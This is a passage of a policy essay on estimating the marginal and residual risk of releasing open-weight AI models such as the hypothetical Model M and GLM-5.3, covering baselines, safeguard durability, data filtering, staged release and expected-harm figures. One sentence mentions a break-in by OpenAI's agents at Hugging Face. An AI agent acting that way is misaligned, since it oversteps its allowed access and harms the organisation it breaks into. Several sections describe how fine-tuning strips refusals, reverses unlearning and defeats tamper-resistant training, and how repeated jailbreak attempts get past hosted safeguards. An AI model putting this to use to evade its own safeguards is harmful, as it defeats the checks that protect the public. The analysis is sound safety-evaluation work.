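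The last of these figures is the most useful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Likewise, "three times as likely" could mean one extra attack in a century or five a year.

### When small additions become a large one

Suppose a rule allows each open release to score at most 10 points above the best earlier open model. Five developers could each add 9 points in turn, and Model M could then add 9.7, without any of them breaking the rule.

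| Release | Modified model's score | Added to the previous release | Added since the start | Chance of six correct answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.5% | – | – | Almost zero |
| First | 12.5% | 9 points | 9 points | Almost zero |
| Second | 21.5% | 9 points | 18 points | 0.01% |
| Third | 30.5% | 9 points | 27 points | 0.08% |
| Fourth | 39.5% | 9 points | 36 points | 0.4% |
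| Fifth | 48.5% | 9 points | 45 points | 1.3% |
| Model M | 58.2% | 9.7 points | 54.7 points | 3.9% |

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each one can look acceptable by itself while the total increase is large. The first five releases add 45 points in this way. Later releases also do more harm than earlier ones. Model M raises the chance of six correct answers by 2.6 points, twice as much as the first five combined.

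A rule that let each release be 20% more dangerous than the last would allow the danger to grow exponentially, to about 2.5 times its original level after five releases (1.2⁵ = 2.49). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns of such exponential growth and calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the problem to the boiling frog, which doesn't notice the water getting hotter.

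*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk, calling it an excuse for building dangerous systems. In its example, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96% (1 − 0.2²). Each developer could therefore claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points while running an 80% risk of causing a disaster.

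Marginal risk is still useful in this example, because the 3.2 points correctly describe what one developer could achieve by stopping alone. But a government that could stop all three developers should look at the 99.2%, and a developer shouldn't use the smaller number to claim that its own work is safe.

Some companies' frameworks already allow similar reasoning. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for letting the company justify a release by how little risk it would add to that from competitors' models.

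Because of these provisions, releasing Model M could also lead the developer of a closed model to relax its filters. Some of the resulting harm would then be a consequence of the release, and a comparison of test scores would miss it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a related danger, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

### Ways to limit the total

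One reply to the accumulation objection is to review releases cumulatively. Tse and colleagues want developers to check periodically whether the overall trend in abilities has changed the right threshold for release. In the series of releases that ends with Model M, a review after the third release would have found an increase of 27 points. But if each model came from a different developer, no single company would have been responsible for the total. A government or an industry body would then be better placed to do the review, though it could stop only future releases.

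Regulators could also fix the date of the baseline. Suppose they keep the starting level of 3.5% and allow a total increase of 30 percentage points. The third release would pass and the fourth would fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate the baseline risk without any language models, then estimates how much risk the models add.

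A fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time. Model M adds 54.7 points to the starting level, but keeping it private would prevent only 9.7 of those points. A developer should therefore report both figures and say which baseline each one uses. Many don't do this, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about whether the baseline included existing AI models.

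The remaining option is an absolute limit. If no open-weight model may exceed 50%, the fifth release passes with 48.5% and Model M fails with 58.2%, whatever its competitors have done. The fixed baseline works in much the same way, because 3.5% plus an allowance of 30 points is a limit of 33.5%, but regulators arrive at that limit by deciding how much risk AI may add rather than how much total risk they will accept.

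*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that total risk is generally harder to measure than marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible. A limit on total risk also achieves less once another developer has exceeded it. Such a limit is still the better basis for deciding whether to publish a model, because a developer can't meet it by pointing to someone else's dangerous model. Marginal risk is more useful for estimating what the decision will change.

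### How long does the added harm last?

If another developer would soon have published an equally capable open model, Model M adds harm only until then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured a related delay, between closed models and open ones. In July 2026 it estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

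The lower end of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so the range probably understates how far V4-Pro lags on this test. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

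These figures estimate how soon a closed model's abilities become available without safeguards. They don't measure how soon a second open model will match the first, which can take much less time. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when AISI tested it, but Kimi K3 outperformed it soon afterwards in a joint UK and US evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

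Suppose an equally capable open model would have appeared three months after Model M. Model M's release would then account for a little over one extra attack in a year instead of five. This assumes that the other developer would have published its model anyway. If it published only because Model M had made such releases normal, Model M's release would also be partly responsible for the later attacks.

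A short delay can still be valuable. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A hospital that fixes its systems during those months is safer when attackers get their tools, so delaying the release of Model M could permanently prevent some attacks.

An open model can also add risk by being cheaper, even if it is no more capable than what already exists. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the same money, an attacker could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Claude Opus 4.5, which an assessor who compared only success rates would miss. These calculations use advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

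The delay of 4 to 7 months may not last. AISI says it doesn't predict whether open models will match the large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Kimi K3 didn't match them, but GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos on two tests soon afterwards. An assessor should therefore use a range of delays and update it after each major release.

### Should defensive benefits be subtracted?

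Defenders can use open-weight models too. On 24 July 2026, a group of companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA published a letter urging US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The letter had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune) and 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that more people can find and fix flaws when models are open, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It gives no figures for these benefits, and many of the companies behind it sell chips, cloud services or security products that could be in greater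 demand if open models spread.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. CBS News quotes him as saying it is "at least as likely" that the opposite will be true.

The best concrete example of open-weight models helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, which turned to them after the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Fable hindered its investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But Hugging Face managed with models that were already available, so the example doesn't show that defenders need every new one. Developers of closed models could also give trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing.

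An assessor who subtracts benefits from harm should measure both against the same baseline. If the assessor counts only the harm that Model M adds to what was possible with the earlier open model, only the added benefit should count too. A hospital that could already check its systems with the earlier model benefits only from the extra flaws that Model M finds. The companies' letter describes the benefits of open weights in general, and comparing all of those benefits with the marginal harm of a single release would make almost any release look worthwhile.

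Some defensive benefits belong in the estimate of harm. Kapoor and colleagues include new defences in their fifth step and mention that open models may help create them. If hospitals used Model M to find and fix weaknesses, and this prevented two of the five extra attacks, the added harm would be three attacks. The assessor would need evidence that hospitals were likely to do this. Tse and colleagues similarly say that the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to better models.

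Other benefits should go in a separate column. A clinic may save hours on medical notes with Model M, but this does not help the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no mechanism for weighing benefits against risks. Subtracting one from the other would also hide how large both are. Even if people could agree on a common unit, a release with 5 units of harm and 4 of benefit would have the same net harm as one with 100 units of harm and 99 of benefit. Yet a 10% error in estimating the harm would change the net figure by 0.5 units for the first release and 10 units for the second.

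## What risk remains after mitigation, and how should it be reported?

Safeguards or defences will stop some of the extra attacks that a release makes possible. ISO, the international standards body, defines residual risk in its risk management vocabulary, *Guide 73*, as the risk remaining after risk treatment, which is anything an organisation does to change a risk. Under this definition, residual risk can include risks nobody has identified.

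For an open-weight model, an assessor should also count a mitigation only to the extent that it would still work against the assumed attacker. Suppose Model M's developer publishes a filter alongside the weights. The filter still protects a clinic whose staff ask a dangerous question by accident, because they have no reason to turn it off, but a fraudster will turn it off straight away. The assessor should therefore give the filter some credit when estimating accidents but none when estimating crime.

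A fraudster can download a copy of the model whose safeguards someone else has removed, so a safeguard built into the weights has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a modified copy.

### Refusals, knowledge removal and tamper-resistant training

Refusal training should get almost no credit for reducing the risk from a deliberate attacker. Model M refuses 98% of dangerous requests as released but only 3% once modified, so the credit should be 3%.

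Tse and colleagues cite evidence that developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it with ordinary, harmless data. For example, a clinic that trains Model M on its medical notes might end up with a model that refuses less than the one it downloaded. An assessor who wants to count refusals as reducing risk among well-meaning users should therefore test some adapted copies too.

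Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. The aim is more durable protection than refusal training gives, but the knowledge usually seems to remain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the November 2025 *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning has been shown to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that as few as ten examples have been enough to bring it back.

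Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard so hard to remove that an attacker would have to come close to retraining the whole model. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how many training steps (small updates to the weights) it withstands. Casper and colleagues found that papers introducing a defence often claim it resists thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the most durable result Casper and colleagues know of was several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

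All three techniques still have some value against people who use the model without modifying it. None should reduce the estimate for the fraudster by much, because anyone equipped to run a few hundred steps can do so with little effort.

### Why tests of durability can mislead

The inventors of a defence can honestly report better results than outsiders find. A defence can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, and the same attack can succeed or fail depending on its settings. A team that tries only a few attacks on its own defence may stop before it finds one that works. TamperBench found defences that withstood a limited attack but failed against a full-strength one.

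Tse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as evidence that the usual evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. When Qi's team and another group examined one of the best-known tamper-resistant methods, it struggled to resist further training and left models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

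Tests can also give a model credit for knowledge it lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers on a standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. A model that knew nothing could therefore look fairly knowledgeable, and a safeguard that had worked could look like a failure. To correct for this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

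An assessor should credit a safeguard with the lowest durability that any independent tester has found. If the inventor reports that it resists 10,000 fine-tuning steps and an outsider removes it in 300, the assessor should use 300. If no outsider has tested it, the report should describe the inventor's figure as an upper limit on durability.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data rather than try to remove it from the model later. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this approach. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology.

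The filter worked in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further review. A small AI model then classified the rest as dangerous or safe. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

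The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than the unfiltered ones and did about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing material into them. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training withstood. Training on unrelated text, as the clinic might do, did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid the other safeguards tested.

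O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the real obstacle is data. The test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Re-teaching a model the dangerous material itself might take tens of thousands of dollars and help from experts.

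Filtering the training data would stop a fraudster unless someone else retrains the model on the missing data. A well-funded group could pay for that data and publish the retrained model, and filtering would give no protection against that copy. Such a group has less reason to share its work than a hobbyist who strips out refusals, so filtering probably holds up better in practice than refusals do. An assessor should label this as a guess, because it depends on people's motives.

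Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the relevant summary. An additional safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this in models that nobody had tampered with. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the text.

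How much this matters depends on what the model adds once the information is available. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model provides limited extra help with material a search engine can find, because a person could find it too. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and if the same is true of models, a filtered model would also be worse at finding and using dangerous material. They know of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering keeps some of its value even when the attacker has web access.

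Several other limits make it risky to apply the result to Model M. The experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters that were weaker than other open models of that size, while GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion. They used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge, not the ability to use it. They covered biology, where dangerous knowledge sits in a fairly small set of documents. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it also helps people write and defend software. Casper and colleagues regard filtering for cyber risks as an open question, and OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss shows that the technique can fall short even in biology.

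Filtering training data also seems to work only against misuse that requires specialist knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it after a little further training, because being offensive takes no such knowledge. A developer therefore can't expect filtering to stop a model from writing scam letters.

Tse and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most durable defences available. This is a better guide than their statement elsewhere that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. A developer who has filtered the data, and has tested a modified copy of the model to confirm that the filtering worked, can claim a real reduction in residual risk.

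### How the UK AI Security Institute ranks the measures

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rated the available measures, based on the best guesses of the institute's technical researchers. The two highest-rated measures were curating the training data, to reduce the risk from releasing a model, and full-access audits, in which the auditor can modify the model to measure the worst it could do.

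The institute comments less favourably on the other measures. Tamper-resistant training can be undone within minutes using dozens of examples. Withholding the weights of a high-risk model can be a strong defence against many of the risks.

An audit belongs at the top of a residual risk estimate because every other entry depends on it, even though an audit alone doesn't make a model safer.

The high ranking for data curation has less independent support than it seems. Researchers at the institute helped write *Deep Ignorance*. Casper, who co-led that study, also led the survey of open problems and helped write the *International AI Safety Report* update. Both documents are favorable to filtering. The institute does cite separate work by Anthropic, which found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones. The field still needs an outside team to try to break a large filtered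 model.

### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually and watches what happens before publishing the weights. Monitoring and bans count fully as mitigations while the model runs only on the developer's machines, but they stop counting once the weights are public.

Z.ai followed this pattern when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It announced the model on 14 August, offered it through its own hosted services, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, according to Axios and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It published the weights on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes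 their approach as permanent and Z.ai's as temporary.

The licence adds little protection. It allows people to run and modify GLM-5.3 and sell services based on it. Only an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion has to pass a security review, and only if it wants to offer the model to outside customers. The review might improve safeguards at a few big cloud companies, but fraudsters don't need permission to use the model.

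One lasting benefit of a staged release is that the developer can find and fix problems before publishing the weights. This only works if early results can delay or cancel the next stage. Z.ai gave a timetable of about two weeks at the start and kept to it. The tests may have found no serious problems, or Z.ai may have planned to publish on that date whatever they found. A developer could remove this ambiguity by stating in advance which test result would stop publication.

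The other is the head start for defenders. Z.ai says its models, working with security teams in China, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public when it announced GLM-5.3, and it was still notifying the affected projects about others. Some of the unpublished flaws may already have had fixes. Even so, a two-week head start looks short compared with the time it takes to fix thousands of flaws and get users to install the fixes, and anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws. A staged release that lasted until most of the serious flaws were fixed would deserve much more credit.

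### Hosting platforms and defences in society

After release, sites such as Hugging Face can remove modified copies, check who is downloading a model, or stop offering the original. The UK AI Security Institute says halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and a developer can try to make a dangerous model obsolete by publishing a safer replacement. Neither step affects copies that people already have. An assessor should therefore treat action by platforms as a delay for new users, and ask how many people had downloaded the model before the platform acted.

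Casper and colleagues note that platforms can also struggle to identify models that break their rules, because there are so many. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version. Some techniques can trace a modified copy back to its original, for instance by hiding a signature in the weights, but a determined person can defeat them. They are more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

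Unlike the mitigations discussed so far, a hospital's backups or a DNA supplier's checks on its customers cannot be disabled by editing a model. The assessor can give credit for these defences if they already exist where an attack might happen, but a plan to improve hospital security in three years does not reduce the risk from a model published today. The assessor also has to avoid counting existing defences twice. If the estimate of an attacker's chance of success already assumes a hospital with good backups, the backups should not lower the risk rating again.

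### An expected-harm calculation

An example with invented figures shows the size of these differences. The crime is rarer and harder than the attack on one hospital, such as shutting down a network that serves several hospitals. Suppose that people attempt it 100 times a year, that each success costs $50 million, and that the modified Model M raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points compared with the best earlier open model.

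Before any mitigation, Model M adds 100 × 0.004 = 0.4 expected successes a year. The residual figure is 0.4 multiplied by the share of the added help that gets past the mitigations.

| Mitigation counted | Share that remains | Expected extra successes a year | Expected extra loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.400 | $20.0 million |
| Hosted service whose safeguards stop 95% | 5% | 0.020 | $1.0 million |
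| Downloaded model whose removable refusals stop 3% | 97% | 0.388 | $19.4 million |
| The same refusals, plus filtering that halves the gain | 48.5% | 0.194 | $9.7 million |

The refusals leave more than 19 times as much risk as the hosted safeguards. An assessor who used the 98% refusal rate of Model M's released version would calculate a remaining risk of 0.008. This would make the download look safer than the hosted service, although its true risk is 48.5 times the calculated figure.

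If the attempts are independent, an expected 0.388 extra successes this year means about a 32% chance of at least one. Expected values are useful for comparing options, but the report should also give this probability for readers who want to know how likely a disaster is.

The hosted figure is also less reliable than it looks, because an attacker can try more than once. If the safeguards stop 95% of attempts and an attacker makes ten independent ones, he gets through 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Bengio and colleagues report a similar rate in practice. When developers tested their models against prompts designed to get around safeguards, skilled attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. A hosted service that stopped only half of its attackers would leave 0.2 expected successes, slightly more than the filtered download. The 95% is realistic only if the operator notices repeated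 attempts and bans the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

For a cyberattack, filtering would probably remove less of the gain than the half used in the filtering row, because harmful and useful knowledge overlap so closely. If it removed a tenth, the residual figure would be 0.349.

An assessor knows less about the number of attempts than about any other input. The results below come from changing only that number, with only the removable refusals counted.

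| Attempts a year | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 1.16 |

All three of these attempt rates could be defensible, so reporting 0.388 to three decimal places would overstate its accuracy. The comparison between the mitigations is more reliable than any of the totals, because the number of attempts cancels out when both face the same attackers.

### Why the range should be wide

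Tse and colleagues say that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that reports should reflect this. They don't say how much more uncertain the estimates are.

Releasing Model M's weights is **irreversible**, so the estimate has to cover a longer period than it would for a hosted model, whose operator could repair weak safeguards after a year. At 0.388 expected successes a year, the total over five years is 1.94, or less if another open model overtakes Model M in that time. A report should therefore state the period it covers and how long the developer expects Model M to stay ahead of other open models.

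**Later improvements** can increase what people can do with weights that are already public. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the gains came from further training. On Z.ai's own figures, the score on ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of known browser flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On a similar test, ExploitGym, the number of tasks completed within a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105. GLM-5.2 had come out in June, so a careful estimate of what its weights made possible could have been badly out of date by mid-August.

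Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 is plausible, since CAISI independently measured 21.4%. Few attackers could match Z.ai's resources, but once Z.ai had published the improved weights, fraudsters could download them.

In the example, if Model M's gain per attempt grew in the same proportion as the ExploitBench score, 0.388 would become about 0.87, or about 2.6 with 300 attempts as well. The range for one year would then run from 0.12 to 2.6. Most of the extra width is above the central estimate, which is appropriate because attackers keep the methods that work and drop the rest. Better defences can lower the figure, but only in places that adopt them.

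Model M's developer cannot narrow the range later because it cannot see how people use the model. The operator of a hosted model can count blocked requests and banned accounts, so after a year it has data about attempts. Model M's developer has to rely on indirect signs, and Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse on comparable hosted services and monitoring modified copies that people share publicly. Both methods miss anyone who works in private, and an attacker who knows that the hosted version is monitored has a good reason to download the weights instead.

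Some misuse becomes known only when victims investigate. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. We know from one such discovery that attacks happen, but not how many others went unnoticed. A year without reports should therefore lower the upper end of Model M's range only slightly.

### What a report should state

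A single word such as "moderate" does not show the choices that produced it. Two assessors could agree on all the evidence about Model M and still differ by a factor of 48.5 if only one of them counted the released version's refusals. Readers can find the source of such a disagreement only if the report states its assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute offers developers an example checklist for describing how they managed the risk of an open release. Five items are essential when reporting the residual risk figure itself.

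| Item | What Model M's report could say |
|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | A fraudster who downloads a copy that someone else has modified, with a separate estimate for a well-funded group that trains the model further |
| Safeguards counted | Refusals at 3%, based on tests of a modified copy. No credit for the licence or for filters published with the weights |
| Baseline | The best earlier open model, modified with equal effort, on the date of release |
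| Range | 0.12 to 2.6 extra successful attacks in the first year, with a central estimate of 0.39 |
| Triggers for a new review | A large improvement in what modified copies can do, evidence of a serious attack, a stronger open model from another developer, or six months without a review |

The entry on safeguards should also name those that did not lower the rating. Developers often describe their safety work at length, and readers will otherwise assume that all of it counted. It helps to say who tested each safeguard and how hard they tried to defeat it.

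The range needs a sentence stating the assumptions behind it. In this case the lower end assumes 30 attempts and no later improvement, and the upper end assumes 300 attempts and an improvement like that of GLM-5.3. A reader who thinks 300 is far too high can then recalculate the upper end.

Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change in the training data, the training methods, the model's design, its use of tools or the way it is released. These triggers suit a developer preparing a new version, but they would miss most of what could change the risk from a model whose weights are already public, because other people make those changes. Model M's report therefore needs triggers that depend on outside events, and a fixed retesting date in case nobody notices those events.

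A review can still lead to action even though the developer can't recall the weights. The developer could warn hospitals about the kinds of attack that modified copies have become good at, ask platforms to stop offering those copies, or hold back the weights of its next model. The report should name who is responsible for watching the triggers, since a developer that has moved on to newer models may have nobody looking at the old one.
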